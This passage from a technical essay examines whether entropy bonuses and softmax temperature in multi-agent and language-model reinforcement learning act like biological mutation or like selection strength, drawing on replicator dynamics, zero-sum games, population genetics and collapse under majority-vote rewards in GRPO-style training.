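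*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) instead changes the equation, multiplying the speed of each estimate by the probability of its action. At a learning rate of 0.01, the new model reproduces the average paths of ordinary Q-learners, including features that the older model missed. But it no longer splits neatly into selection and mutation. The constant in step 5 cancels only when all estimates update at the same speed, and without that cancellation the current policy alone does not determine the next one. The resting points stay the same if rewards are immediate, since each estimate must still equal its reward. The mutation reading is therefore exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, but only approximate for the path ordinary Q-learning takes to a resting point.

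Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) support the reading with a proof in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*. They call the second part "the mutation process" and set all payoffs to zero so that it acts alone. The policy's entropy then rises at a rate of τ times the variance of ln x_i, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. If every action has some probability, this variance is positive unless all the probabilities are equal, so the term pushes the policy steadily towards uniform.

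In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a survey of correspondences between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) calls the result the replicator-mutator dynamics and writes that the entropy term "acts as mutation". He claims this is exact only for frequency-adjusted learning. By contrast, *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi--Agent Learning* (2009) holds that the entropy term has no direct analogue in population biology.

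### What the entropy term and mutation have in common

When mutants spread evenly, the mutation term in the replicator equation is μ(1/n − x_i). Like the entropy term, it raises entropy when it acts alone, and the two terms are almost identical close to the uniform policy. If x_i differs from 1/n by a small amount, the entropy term pushes it back by τ times that amount, and mutation by μ times that amount. This is the best mathematical support for the view, because τ and μ are the same quantity in that region.

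For two actions and τ = μ = 1, the two terms raise the rarer action's share at these rates:

| Share of the rarer action | Push from the entropy term | Push from mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 25% | 0.206 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.198 | 0.400 |
| 1% | 0.045 | 0.490 |
| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.4999 |

The agreement weakens as an action becomes rare, but even the small push in the last row is large relative to the action's share. With payoffs of 1 and 0, τ = 0.5 and α = 1, if an agent takes B once in a million choices, B's share grows by a factor of e in less than a tenth of a time unit. Kianercy and Galstyan show that for two players with two actions each, the pure policies are unstable resting points at any temperature above zero. A policy that starts with some probability on both actions settles at a mix of both.

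A large enough mutation or entropy term also leaves only one resting point. In the coordination game where each type earns 1 from its own kind and 0 from the other, the threshold is μ = 0.5 for mutation and, by Kianercy and Galstyan's condition, τ = 0.5 for entropy. Below the threshold, where the learner settles still depends on its starting policy.

These similarities have led some researchers to treat the two terms as interchangeable. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, simulate road traffic with agents that respond imperfectly to payoffs. They describe temperature as a mutation rate, write down the replicator equation with even mutation, and then present the entropy version as an equivalent form. It isn't equivalent. With payoffs of 1 and 0, the two equations settle at different shares of the worse action:

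| τ or μ | Worse action under the entropy term | Worse action under mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |

Pham and colleagues want their agents to settle at a quantal response equilibrium, where each player's policy is the softmax of its payoffs against the others' policies. Their proof that the resting points are such equilibria uses only the entropy version and would fail for the mutation equation they wrote first.

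### Why matching pennies cycles and what stops it

The strongest practical evidence for the view comes from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Learning driven by payoffs alone often fails to settle in these games, and adding either an entropy term or a mutation term can make it settle.

In matching pennies, let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Under the replicator equation,

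dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and dy/dt = −y(1 − y)(4x − 2).

At the only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, both players choose heads half the time. Suppose player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%. Player 2 profits from mismatches, so it moves towards tails. By the time player 1 has come back to 50%, player 2 is down to 20% heads. Player 1 now profits from tails and overshoots to 20% heads, which draws player 2 back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

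The orbit returns exactly to its starting point because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes. One player's movement raises it by as much as the other's lowers it. In this example the product stays at 0.04, below its maximum of 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can't reach the equilibrium unless something raises the product.

Both the entropy term and even mutation do so, because each always moves both players towards 50%, which raises x(1 − x) and y(1 − y). The product therefore rises until both players mix evenly. Near the equilibrium, each circuit takes about 6.3 units of time with either term, and when τ or μ is 0.1, each circuit reduces the distance from the equilibrium by 47%.

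Kianercy and Galstyan reach the same conclusion for the entropy term, with an argument that also covers other games with two players and two actions. They describe each policy by the logarithm of the odds on its first action. In these coordinates, the area of a cloud of starting points stays constant over time if the temperature is zero and shrinks steadily if it is above zero. A closed orbit would enclose a constant area, so none can exist at temperatures above zero, and every path ends at a resting point. They published the claim in 2012 with only part of the argument, and Yang and colleagues later supplied a formal proof.

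Real training takes finite steps, which makes the cycling worse. Garrido-Merchán lets two players repeatedly adjust one number each, x and y, with payoffs of xy and −xy. Each player follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.1. Every step increases their distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5%, so the distance grows from 1.41 to 3.83 after 200 steps. A smaller step only slows the spiral. If each player's gradient also includes a pull towards zero of 0.1 times its number, the distance falls to 0.52 over the same 200 steps.

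He simulates two rock-paper-scissors players who use multiplicative weights, a rule that applies softmax to the running total of payoffs. Their combined divergence from the even mix rises from 0.036 to 1.20 in 2,000 steps. The players' average policies still approach the equilibrium, but their current policies become easier to beat. This matters for AI systems because developers usually deploy the latest policy, not an average over training.

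*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) cites a proof by Leslie and Collins that two copies of frequency-adjusted Q-learning converge when they play each other in zero-sum games. There is no such guarantee outside zero-sum games. Sato and Crutchfield's simulations contradict Garrido-Merchán's summary table, which lists entropy regularisation as convergent in all games. They changed the payoffs for ties in rock-paper-scissors so that the game was no longer zero-sum, and let memory fade at a rate of 0.01. When ties gave one player 0.5 and the other 0.025, the players followed a stable cycle. When the second player instead lost 0.365 on each tie, the players' behaviour was chaotic. A strong enough entropy term would force convergence, but the resulting policies would respond little to payoffs.

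### Removing the bias by moving the reference

Matching pennies hides the bias that both terms introduce, because its equilibrium is the even mix towards which they pull. Suppose instead that player 1 wins 3 when both coins show heads, wins 1 when both show tails and loses 1 on a mismatch, and that player 2's payoffs are the negatives of these. In equilibrium, each player shows heads a third of the time. With an entropy term at τ = 0.1, play settles at 34.6% heads for player 1 and 32.3% for player 2. With even mutation at μ = 0.1, it settles at 34.7% and 32.2%.

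Lowering τ or μ reduces this bias but also weakens the damping. At a value of 0.01, each circuit around the equilibrium in matching pennies brings the players only 6% closer to it, compared with 47% at 0.1.

A moving reference avoids the trade-off. The players replace the even mix with a reference policy, learn until they settle, make the policy they have reached the new reference, and repeat. With a KL penalty of weight 1 in the uneven game, they settle at these points:

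| Reference | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 46.6% | 31.1% |
| After 1 move | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| After 2 moves | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| After 3 moves | 30.5% | 32.7% |
| After 4 moves | 32.0% | 34.5% |
| After 5 moves | 33.4% | 34.4% |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Each move reduces the remaining error by about 40%, even though the penalty never weakens. The method works because the penalty exerts no pull on a policy that equals its reference. If the players settle exactly at the reference, the payoffs alone must balance there, which in this game happens only at the equilibrium.

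Perolat and colleagues built regularised Nash dynamics on this principle in 2021. Their method subtracts a multiple of ln(x_i/ρ_i) from a player's reward for action i, where ρ_i is the reference probability, and adds the same amount to the opponent's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. On average the subtraction is a KL penalty, so the method is not literally mutation. Garrido-Merchán identifies the method as the mechanism behind DeepNash, a program that learned Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which pieces they face. DeepNash ranked among the top three players on the Gravon games site in 2022.

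Abe and colleagues do use literal mutation. Their mutation-driven follow-the-regularised-leader (2022) adds μ(c_i − x_i)/x_i to the payoff of each action, where c_i is the share of mutants that adopt that action. These terms average to zero over the policy, so the replicator equation becomes x_i(r_i − r̄) + μ(c_i − x_i), which is selection plus mutation at a fixed rate. They proved that the players' current policies converge to a point near the equilibrium. In 2023 they showed that a related method reaches the equilibrium itself if the players keep updating the mutant shares c_i.

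Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses a KL penalty. Each update balances the current payoffs against distance from the last policy and distance from a reference policy called the magnet. If the magnet is uniform, the penalty for distance from the magnet is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Sokota and colleagues proved that with a fixed magnet and small enough steps, the players approach a quantal response equilibrium, and the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. To approach the equilibrium of the original game, a designer can lower this penalty over time or let the magnet follow the policy.

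| Method | Added term | Literal mutation? | What removes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised Nash dynamics | KL penalty | No | Resetting the reference to the policy reached |
| Mutation-driven follow-the-regularised-leader | Mutation at a fixed rate | Yes | Updating the distribution of mutants, in the 2023 version |
| Magnetic mirror descent | KL penalty, or entropy bonus if the magnet is uniform | No | Moving the magnet or lowering the penalty |

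Success in zero-sum games therefore doesn't show that an entropy term is mutation, since a KL penalty and literal mutation both stop the cycling and both lose their bias when the reference moves. The methods share a pull towards a reference policy. Once the reference follows the policy, even literal mutation becomes less like biological mutation at a fixed rate into every type, because new mutants are drawn mainly from behaviours that are already common.

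Researchers have continued to develop both mutation and entropy terms. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues connect the random learning of several agents to the replicator equation with literal mutation, which lets them analyse convergence through the simpler, deterministic equation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods over thousands of runs in zero-sum games with hidden information. More specialised algorithms did not outperform general-purpose policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which can use an ordinary entropy bonus.

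## The view that temperature is selection strength and entropy a change of objective

Models of finite populations usually have one parameter for selection strength and another for mutation. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco introduce a "temperature of selection", equal to 1/β, which sets the balance between selection and random drift (changes due to luck in who copies whom). Their model has no mutation. If AI researchers use the word in the same way, a higher softmax temperature weakens selection, an entropy bonus changes what training rewards, and neither supplies new variants as mutation does.

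### The same function under two names

With two actions, softmax gives A the probability

exp(Q_A/τ) / (exp(Q_A/τ) + exp(Q_B/τ)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(Q_A/τ) turns this into

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_A − Q_B)/τ)),

which is the Fermi rule with β = 1/τ. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, point out this reduction. Pham and colleagues state a version for reinforcement learning, in which the best policy under an entropy bonus of weight τ is a softmax response to payoffs with β = 1/τ. This fits poorly with their description of temperature as a mutation rate, because it makes temperature a measure of how weakly a player responds to payoffs.

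Gao and Pavel also describe how softmax can arise from random errors in judging payoffs. If a player adds an independent error to each action's score, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution with a spread proportional to τ, and picks the action with the highest total, the chance of picking each action is exactly its softmax probability. Temperature then measures how badly the player misjudges payoffs. Such errors rarely reverse a large difference in payoffs, whereas mutation is equally likely whatever the difference.

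Copying can't bring back a type that has died out, but temperature does affect which type takes over. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco consider 20 players in a prisoner's dilemma where every defector earns 21 more in total than every cooperator. If half the players start as cooperators, their formula gives cooperators a 50% chance of taking over at β = 0, 11% at β = 0.01 and less than one in a billion at β = 0.1. For a large population, they approximate the process by

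dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2) + √(x(1 − x)/N) · ξ,

where x is the share of A, π_A and π_B are the payoffs, tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and ξ is random noise. The first term is selection and the second is drift. Both are zero when x is 0 or 1, at any temperature.

Raising the temperature can even have the opposite effect to raising the mutation rate. Harper and Fryer (2015), in *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations*, study a Moran process in which β, μ and the population size are three separate parameters. One of their games is hawk-dove, where an individual earns 1 against its own type and 2 against the other, so each type does better when it is rare. They find that stronger selection makes the even mix more common. With ten individuals, and a probability μ that each newborn switches type, the population is uniform for these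 shares of the time:

| | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.2 (β = 5) | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| τ = 1 (β = 1) | 50% | 6% |

At the higher temperature, selection protects the rare type less, so chance eliminates it more often. A higher mutation rate brings it back sooner. If temperature were a mutation rate, moving down the table and moving right would change the numbers in the same direction.

*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) also treats mutation and selection strength as separate, and varies the mutation rate while holding selection strength at 1. It cautions that, in a very large population, the Fermi rule matches the standard replicator equation only when selection is weak, because the tanh function in the Fermi rule's dynamics is then close to a straight line.

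These examples all involve copying, however. A Q-learner is more like an introspective player, because it keeps a score for every action, even those it hasn't used lately. For such learners, temperature does produce variety without mutation. The identity β = 1/τ shows that this variety comes from weak selection rather than a separate source, but it doesn't show that weak selection is a poor substitute for mutation.

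### An entropy bonus sets a new target

The other half of the case concerns the objective. Let r_i be the reward for action i, let Z be the sum of exp(r_i/τ) over all actions, and let q be the softmax policy, with q_i = exp(r_i/τ)/Z. No other policy p scores as high as q on expected reward plus τ times entropy. The proof takes four steps:

1. Taking logarithms in the definition of q gives r_i = τ ln q_i + τ ln Z.
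2. The expected reward of p is therefore Σ p_i r_i = τ Σ p_i ln q_i + τ ln Z.
3. Adding the entropy bonus, −τ Σ p_i ln p_i, gives a total of τ ln Z − τ Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i).
4. The last sum is the KL divergence of p from q. Because ln y is at most y − 1, the sum of p_i ln(q_i/p_i) is at most Σ q_i − Σ p_i = 0, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only when p equals q.

The highest possible score is therefore τ ln Z, and only softmax achieves it. Gao and Pavel reach the same result through constrained optimisation. They use the fact that entropy curves downwards everywhere, so the objective has a single peak.

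With payoffs of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, a perfect optimiser with unlimited time would still choose B 11.9% of the time, because doing so maximises the objective once the entropy bonus is included. In a population with mutation, by contrast, B persists even though selection always acts against it. An engineer who measures only reward will see a shortfall in both cases.

The change of objective matters more when decisions come in sequence. Pham and colleagues define the value of a policy as the sum of reward and weighted entropy over all future steps, so a policy can increase its value by leading the agent to places with more options. Suppose an agent chooses between a left door, which leads to a room with one action and a reward of 1, and a right door, which leads to a room with ten actions that each give a reward of 0.8. With τ = 0.5, the right-hand room has a value of 0.8 + 0.5 ln 10 = 1.95,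 and the best policy opens the right door 87% of the time. The best policy favours the right door at any τ above about 0.09. An agent that compared the rewards correctly but picked a door at random 1% of the time would open the left door 99.5% of the time.

Selection alone can also produce a KL term. Nakashima and Kobayashi (2024), in *Ancestral Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a large population of policies that reproduce in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the total reward from one run. With mutation switched off, the policy with the highest value of

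(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

takes over. By the same algebra as in the proof above, this quantity equals the highest score that any distribution over runs can get on expected reward minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the runs that the policy itself produces. Nakashima and Kobayashi interpret the KL term as encouraging exploration. It doesn't preserve diversity here, since one policy still takes over. What it does is favour policies with variable rewards. At β = 2, a policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability counts as earning 0.72, while a policy that always earns 0.5 counts as earning 0.5. A KL term in the mathematics of a learning population is therefore no evidence of mutation.

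Aram Galstyan's 2009 paper *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi--Agent Learning* contains the plainest denial that entropy acts as mutation. Galstyan studies Q-learners that choose any number between 0 and 1, such as a bid in an auction. Their learning equation has the same two parts as the equation for learners with a short list of actions. He attributes the entropic part to softmax choice and writes that it "does not have a direct analogue in population biology".

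The paper is less consistent than that sentence suggests. It refers to the "entropy (mutation) term" in its review of earlier work, and later says that a temperature above zero guarantees diversity in the population. Galstyan's objection is mainly about where the term comes from. He contrasts his model with one that adds mutation as diffusion, which does behave differently. Diffusion moves probability from each action to its neighbours, so a bid of 0.50 leads to bids of 0.49 and 0.51, and any gap in the range of bids fills from its edges. The entropic term takes no account of neighbouring actions, so an empty gap stays empty.

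### What temperature means in population genetics

Population genetics has a well-developed analogy with temperature of its own. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, calculated how often a finite population has each possible genotype in the long run. Like Fudenberg and Imhof, they assume that mutation is rare enough for the population to be nearly always uniform. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, give a general derivation. For the Moran process it runs as follows:

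1. A population of N with genotype i produces mutants of genotype j at a rate Nμ_ij, and each mutant takes over with a probability that depends only on the ratio of their fitnesses, f_j/f_i.
2. The probability that a j mutant takes over a population of i, divided by the probability of the reverse takeover, is (f_j/f_i)^(N−1).
3. In the long run, switches from i to j are as frequent as switches from j to i. The time spent at j, divided by the time spent at i, is therefore (μ_ij/μ_ji) · (f_j/f_i)^(N−1).
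4. The share of time spent at genotype i is thus proportional to m_i · exp((N − 1) ln f_i), where m_i is the share it would have if all genotypes were equally fit.

This is the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which gives the probability that a system at a fixed temperature has each possible energy. Log fitness corresponds to negative energy, and N − 1 to inverse temperature. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) restates the Moran case with even mutation, where m_i cancels and the shares are proportional to f_i^(N−1). Sella and Hirsh emphasise that, because of the balance in step 3, harmful replacements are as frequent as beneficial ones in the long run.

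Suppose that one of two genotypes is 1% fitter than the other. It then has these shares of the time:

| Population size | Equal mutation rates | Mutation towards the worse genotype ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 73.0% | 21.3% |
| 1,001 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

Doubling both mutation rates would change none of these figures, because the overall mutation rate only determines how quickly the population moves between genotypes. Mutation's bias towards particular genotypes enters through m_i. Temperature in this analogy corresponds to drift, and a small population is "hot" because drift often overrides selection. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* notes that Sella and Hirsh treat mutation bias as a "chemical potential", while Berg and colleagues call it a mutational entropy. Barton and Coe (2009), in *On the application of statistical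 physics to evolutionary biology*, extend the analogy to populations that contain several variants of a gene at once. They too use population size as the inverse temperature and give mutation its own potential function.

Sella and Hirsh also define a free fitness, modelled on free energy in physics, which balances selection against drift. The softmax proof shows that, with even mutation, the long-run distribution maximises average log fitness plus 1/(N − 1) times entropy. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* uses "free fitness" for the logarithm of the normalising sum, which corresponds to ln Z in the proof and so measures the maximum value of that objective. The paper uses the Wright–Fisher population model instead, in which the inverse temperature is twice the effective population size.

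With uneven mutation, the entropy in this expression becomes a KL penalty with m as the reference. The mathematics of rare mutation therefore closely matches that of KL-regularised training, though the correspondence differs from the one the mutation reading suggests. The weight of the penalty corresponds to drift and the reference policy to the pattern of mutation, while nothing in the objective corresponds to the mutation rate.

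The result depends on several assumptions, which Manhart and colleagues set out:

- **Rare mutation.** For a stretch of L genetic letters, the mutation rate per letter must be no more than about 1/(L N ln N). With ten letters and a population of 1,000, that is about 1.4 in 100,000.
- **Fixed conditions.** The population size is constant, and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on what the others are doing. This rules out most games.
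- **Reversible mutation.** With equal fitness, every switch must be as frequent as its reverse in the long run. Mutation that tends to run in a circle, from genotype 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, breaks this rule.
- **Independence.** Reproduction is asexual, but enough genetic exchange takes place for the stretch to evolve separately from the rest of the genome.

Under these assumptions, the formula is exact for the Moran process. Manhart and colleagues find that it is still a good approximation for the Wright–Fisher process, even when selection is fairly strong.

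Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, also stress that the link between small populations and high temperature came from a model with rare, independent mutations and a constant environment. In their own, broader theory, population size corresponds to the number of molecules, and "evolutionary temperature" is a separate quantity. So the match between temperature and drift is a theorem for one class of models, not for evolution in general.

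It also offers only limited support to opponents of the mutation reading. A softmax policy spreads probability across actions at every moment, whereas Sella and Hirsh's population almost always has a single genotype and varies only over long periods. Without mutation, the population would stay at one genotype permanently, and the Boltzmann distribution would no longer describe it.

### What happens to an action with no probability

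The clearest mathematical difference between an entropy term and mutation appears when an action's probability x approaches zero. The inflow from even mutation over n actions then tends to μ/n, whereas the entropy term adds

τx(ln(1/x) − H),

where H is the policy's entropy. For a rare action this behaves like τ · x · ln(1/x). The logarithm grows as x shrinks, but x shrinks faster, so the inflow vanishes at zero. Dividing each inflow by x shows how fast the action grows relative to its current share. For two actions, with τ = μ = 1 and no difference in payoff, the relative growth rates are:

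| Share of the action | Entropy term | Even mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.5 | 49 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 500,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 500 billion |
| 0 | Stays at zero | Returns at an absolute rate of 0.5 |

The same contrast shows up if mutation is written as an objective. For a single learner with fixed rewards, natural policy gradient on

expected reward + (μ/n) Σ ln x_i

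gives exactly the replicator equation with even mutation. This weakens the claim that an entropy bonus changes the objective and mutation does not, since in this setting both can take the form of a bonus. The bonuses differ in shape. Apart from constants, the entropy bonus charges τ times the KL divergence of the policy from the even mix, while mutation charges μ times the divergence of the even mix from the policy. Giving up an action altogether costs at most τ ln n under the first charge and an infinite amount under the second.

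Supporters of the mutation reading can reply that a softmax policy never completely gives up an action. In Kianercy and Galstyan's log-odds coordinates, where u = ln(x/(1 − x)), the entropy term is a pull of −τu. An action with zero probability has log-odds of minus infinity, which a policy that starts with finite log-odds can't reach in a finite time. The pull also strengthens as the action becomes rarer, so recovery is fairly quick even for very rare actions. If the payoffs are equal and τ = 1, an action's probability rises to 10% in 1.8 units of time from one in a million, in 2.5 from one in a trillion, and in 5.8 from 10^−300. Mutation with μ = 1 is faster, taking about 0.2 units even from zero.

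This reply is correct for the ideal equation, and it leaves only a few situations in which an action's probability is exactly zero. A designer may block an action from the start, and the entropy term will never unblock it. Rounding can also produce a zero, as in α-Rank. With a payoff gap of 1 and τ = 0.001, the worse action's softmax share is about 10^−434, which a computer would normally store as zero. Uniform mutation with μ = 0.001 would keep the same action at about 0.05%.

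The remaining dispute is partly about what "mutation" should mean. The entropy term qualifies if mutation is anything that stops a behaviour from disappearing, provided the policy starts with some probability on each action. It doesn't qualify if mutation must supply variants at a rate that ignores both payoffs and current shares, because the inflow to a behaviour depends on its current share, and the share at which the behaviour settles depends on payoffs. The dispute is also about how well the ideal equation describes training. A policy that learns from its own samples gets no reward signal for an action it never draws, and may take far longer to recover that action than the equation predicts.

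## The view that it depends on where the noise enters the training update

Hwang and Hwang show that whether a noise term works can depend on where it enters the training update. Both views so far assume that its effect is the same everywhere. In their experiments, a bonus for rare answers keeps a language model's answers varied if the training code adds it before one particular division, but fails at the same strength if the code adds it afterwards. They study a kind of training that collapses easily because the reward comes from the model's own answers.

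### Agreement as a coordination game

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced the method, which requires no labelled answers. The model answers each question many times, and every sample that matches the most frequent answer earns a reward of 1. This often works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) finds that label-free methods recover most of the gain from training on correct answers. But the reward reinforces whatever answer the model already prefers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period of training in which the correct answer loses its majority, after which the reward is no longer reliable.

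Hwang and Hwang begin with a simpler version, the agreement reward. It pays answer i the probability that another sample gives the same answer, which is p_i, the answer's own share of the policy. This is the coordination game described earlier, with answers as the types. Under natural policy gradient, the shares follow the replicator equation

dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i − S),

where S, the sum of all the squared shares, is the probability that two samples agree. If one of ten answers has a share of 20% and the others have 8.9% each, S is 11.1%. The leader then grows at a relative rate of 0.089, while the others shrink at 0.022, and the gap keeps widening until one answer has everything.

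### A leak and a term in the loss

Hwang and Hwang compare two ways of keeping the other answers alive. The first, which they call a leak, mixes the policy after each training step. They define it for answers that pass probability to their neighbours. If every answer is a neighbour of every other, it amounts to

p_i ← (1 − ε) p_i + ε/n.

Each answer loses a fraction ε of its probability, and the lost probability is split equally among all n answers. This is literal mutation, because the fraction that moves doesn't depend on the rewards.

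The second way, smoothing, adds to the training objective a bonus equal to c times the average of ln p_i over all n answers. Under natural policy gradient, this bonus reproduces even mutation, with c in place of μ. The two methods can therefore produce the same equation, but their coefficients mean different things.

Let η be the learning rate, the number that scales each training step. The reward changes p_i by about η p_i(p_i − S) per step, and the leak changes it by ε(1/n − p_i). Taking η outside a bracket gives a total of

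η [p_i(p_i − S) + (ε/η)(1/n − p_i)].

Where the policy settles thus depends on ε/η, the ratio of the leak to the learning rate. If an engineer cuts the learning rate to a tenth and leaves the leak unchanged, mutation becomes ten times stronger relative to selection. With a term in the loss, η multiplies both the term and the reward, so the balance between them depends only on the coefficient c. The threshold for the loss term therefore depends on the objective and doesn't change with the learning rate.

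Hwang and Hwang tested this on a small network that chooses among 256 ordered actions, such as positions of a robot joint. Smoothing here spreads probability to nearby actions. They measured the smallest coefficient that prevented collapse, first with the smoothing in the loss and then with the smoothing as a separate step of fixed size:

| Learning rate for the reward | Threshold in the loss | Threshold as a separate step |
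|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 0.892 |

As the learning rate increases, the middle column hardly changes, while the last rises almost in proportion. Replacing plain gradient steps with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, raised the thresholds in the middle column by about 5%. In theory, the optimiser doesn't move the resting points of a loss term when gradients are exact. Hwang and Hwang attribute the small increase to sampling noise, which AdamW turns into larger movements.

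### Three regimes

With smoothing, the equation for the agreement reward becomes

dp_i/dt = p_i (p_i − S) + c (1/n − p_i).

Its stable resting points follow from a short calculation, for three or more answers:

1. Near the even mix, let p_i be 1/n + d_i, where the small deviations d_i sum to zero. S then stays at 1/n, apart from terms in d_i². The reward increases d_i at a rate of d_i/n and smoothing reduces it at a rate of c·d_i, so the even mix is stable only if c is above 1/n.
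2. At any resting point, each share solves the quadratic p² − (S + c)p + c/n = 0. The answers therefore have at most two different shares.
3. Suppose that one answer has the larger share, M, and the rest have (1 − M)/(n − 1) each. The two solutions of a quadratic multiply to its last term, here c/n, so c = n M(1 − M)/(n − 1).
4. M(1 − M) is at most 1/4. A resting point with one leader therefore exists only if c is no more than n/(4(n − 1)).

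Hwang and Hwang prove that such a point is stable if M is above one half, and that resting points with several joint leaders are never stable. Below 1/n, almost every starting policy ends with one dominant answer. Above n/(4(n − 1)), every policy ends at the even mix. Between the two boundaries, both outcomes are stable, and the start decides. For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278. If the nine trailing answers start out equal, the leader ends as follows:

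| c | Final share of the leading answer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.3% |
| 0.15 | 83.9% if it starts above 16.1%, otherwise 10% |
| 0.2 | 76.5% if it starts above 23.5%, otherwise 10% |
| 0.25 | 65.8% if it starts above 34.2%, otherwise 10% |
| 0.3 | 10% |

Preventing collapse therefore takes a smaller coefficient early in training. Bringing a leading answer back to the even mix takes a coefficient of 0.142 when that answer is at 15%, but 0.278 when it is at 50% or more. With two answers, both boundaries equal 0.5, the same threshold as in the two-type coordination game with even mutation, so there is no middle regime.

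An entropy bonus also produces three regimes under natural policy gradient. The lower boundary is again 1/n, because the entropy term and mutation are nearly identical close to the even mix. The upper boundary is lower than mutation's, at about 0.219 for ten answers. On this problem, treating the bonus as mutation correctly predicts when a varied policy is safe from collapse but overestimates the coefficient needed to make a collapsed one varied again.

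The middle regime also appears in a real language model. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on 64 ten-option questions that it answered with a single letter. With groups of 16 samples, both predicted boundaries fall to 14/16 of their original values, to 0.0875 and 0.243. When they slowly raised c from a collapsed start, the policy spread out again at 0.243 in three runs and 0.240 in a fourth. When they slowly lowered c from a varied start, it collapsed only at 0.103 to 0.119. At c = 0.15, the policy was therefore collapsed or varied depending on how it had started.

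These numbers depend on the reward. With *TTRL*'s majority reward, ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries rise to 0.363 and 0.766.

### Which methods can prevent collapse

Hwang and Hwang sort common training methods by whether they create a stable varied policy under such rewards:

| Method | Can it prevent collapse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | No | It only changes the speed of training |
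| Limits on step size; the Adam optimiser | No | They don't move the resting points, though they can affect which one training reaches |
| GRPO's division by the standard deviation | No | It only rescales terms that it doesn't divide |
| KL penalty | Partly | It pulls towards the reference policy, and GRPO doesn't divide it |
| Smoothing towards the even mix | Yes | It has the boundaries 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)) |
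| Entropy bonus | Yes | It has a lower boundary of 1/n and an upper boundary that depends on n |
| Bonus for rare answers | Yes | Its threshold depends on which side of the division it enters |
| Leak | Yes | Its threshold is a ratio of mixing rate to learning rate |

The first row may surprise engineers who raise the sampling temperature to keep answers varied, because a higher temperature at most slows the collapse. Suppose the model samples from softmax(z/T), where z are its logits, and training computes the gradients at the same temperature. Let y = z/T, so that the sampled policy is softmax(y). A small change in z changes y by 1/T as much, so the gradient for z is 1/T times the gradient for y. Converting the step in z back into a step in y divides it by T again. The sampled policy therefore follows the same path at 1/T² of the speed, so at T = 2 it takes four times as long to reach the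 same collapsed policy. Under natural policy gradient, the temperature doesn't change the speed either.

In simulations with 64 combinations of settings, 62 collapsed onto the same answer. The policy at temperature 1, the one a user would normally use, collapsed sooner with hotter sampling, after 100 steps with T = 2 compared with 950 with T = 1. This happened because training keeps widening the gaps between logits until even the heated policy is concentrated. The view that temperature is selection strength therefore fits softmax temperature in Q-learning, but not sampling temperature in these simulations.

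### What GRPO's division does to a term outside it

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that two well-known variants of GRPO differ from it in how they treat the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, and DAPO changes which groups count. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the reward, which changes the reward's weight relative to any term in the training objective that GRPO doesn't divide.

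Hwang and Hwang show that if GRPO divides only the reward part of the update by the standard deviation of the rewards, a regularisation coefficient of c gives the same resting points as c times the standard deviation would give without the division. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half of the samples earn the reward, 0.3 when 90% do and 0.1 when 99% do. A coefficient of 0.1 is then equivalent to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively, so the regularisation term weakens as the policy concentrates, which is when it is most needed. If GRPO divides both parts by the same number, the resting points do not change. The proof treats the standard deviation as a smooth function of the policy, which is only approximately true for real groups of samples.

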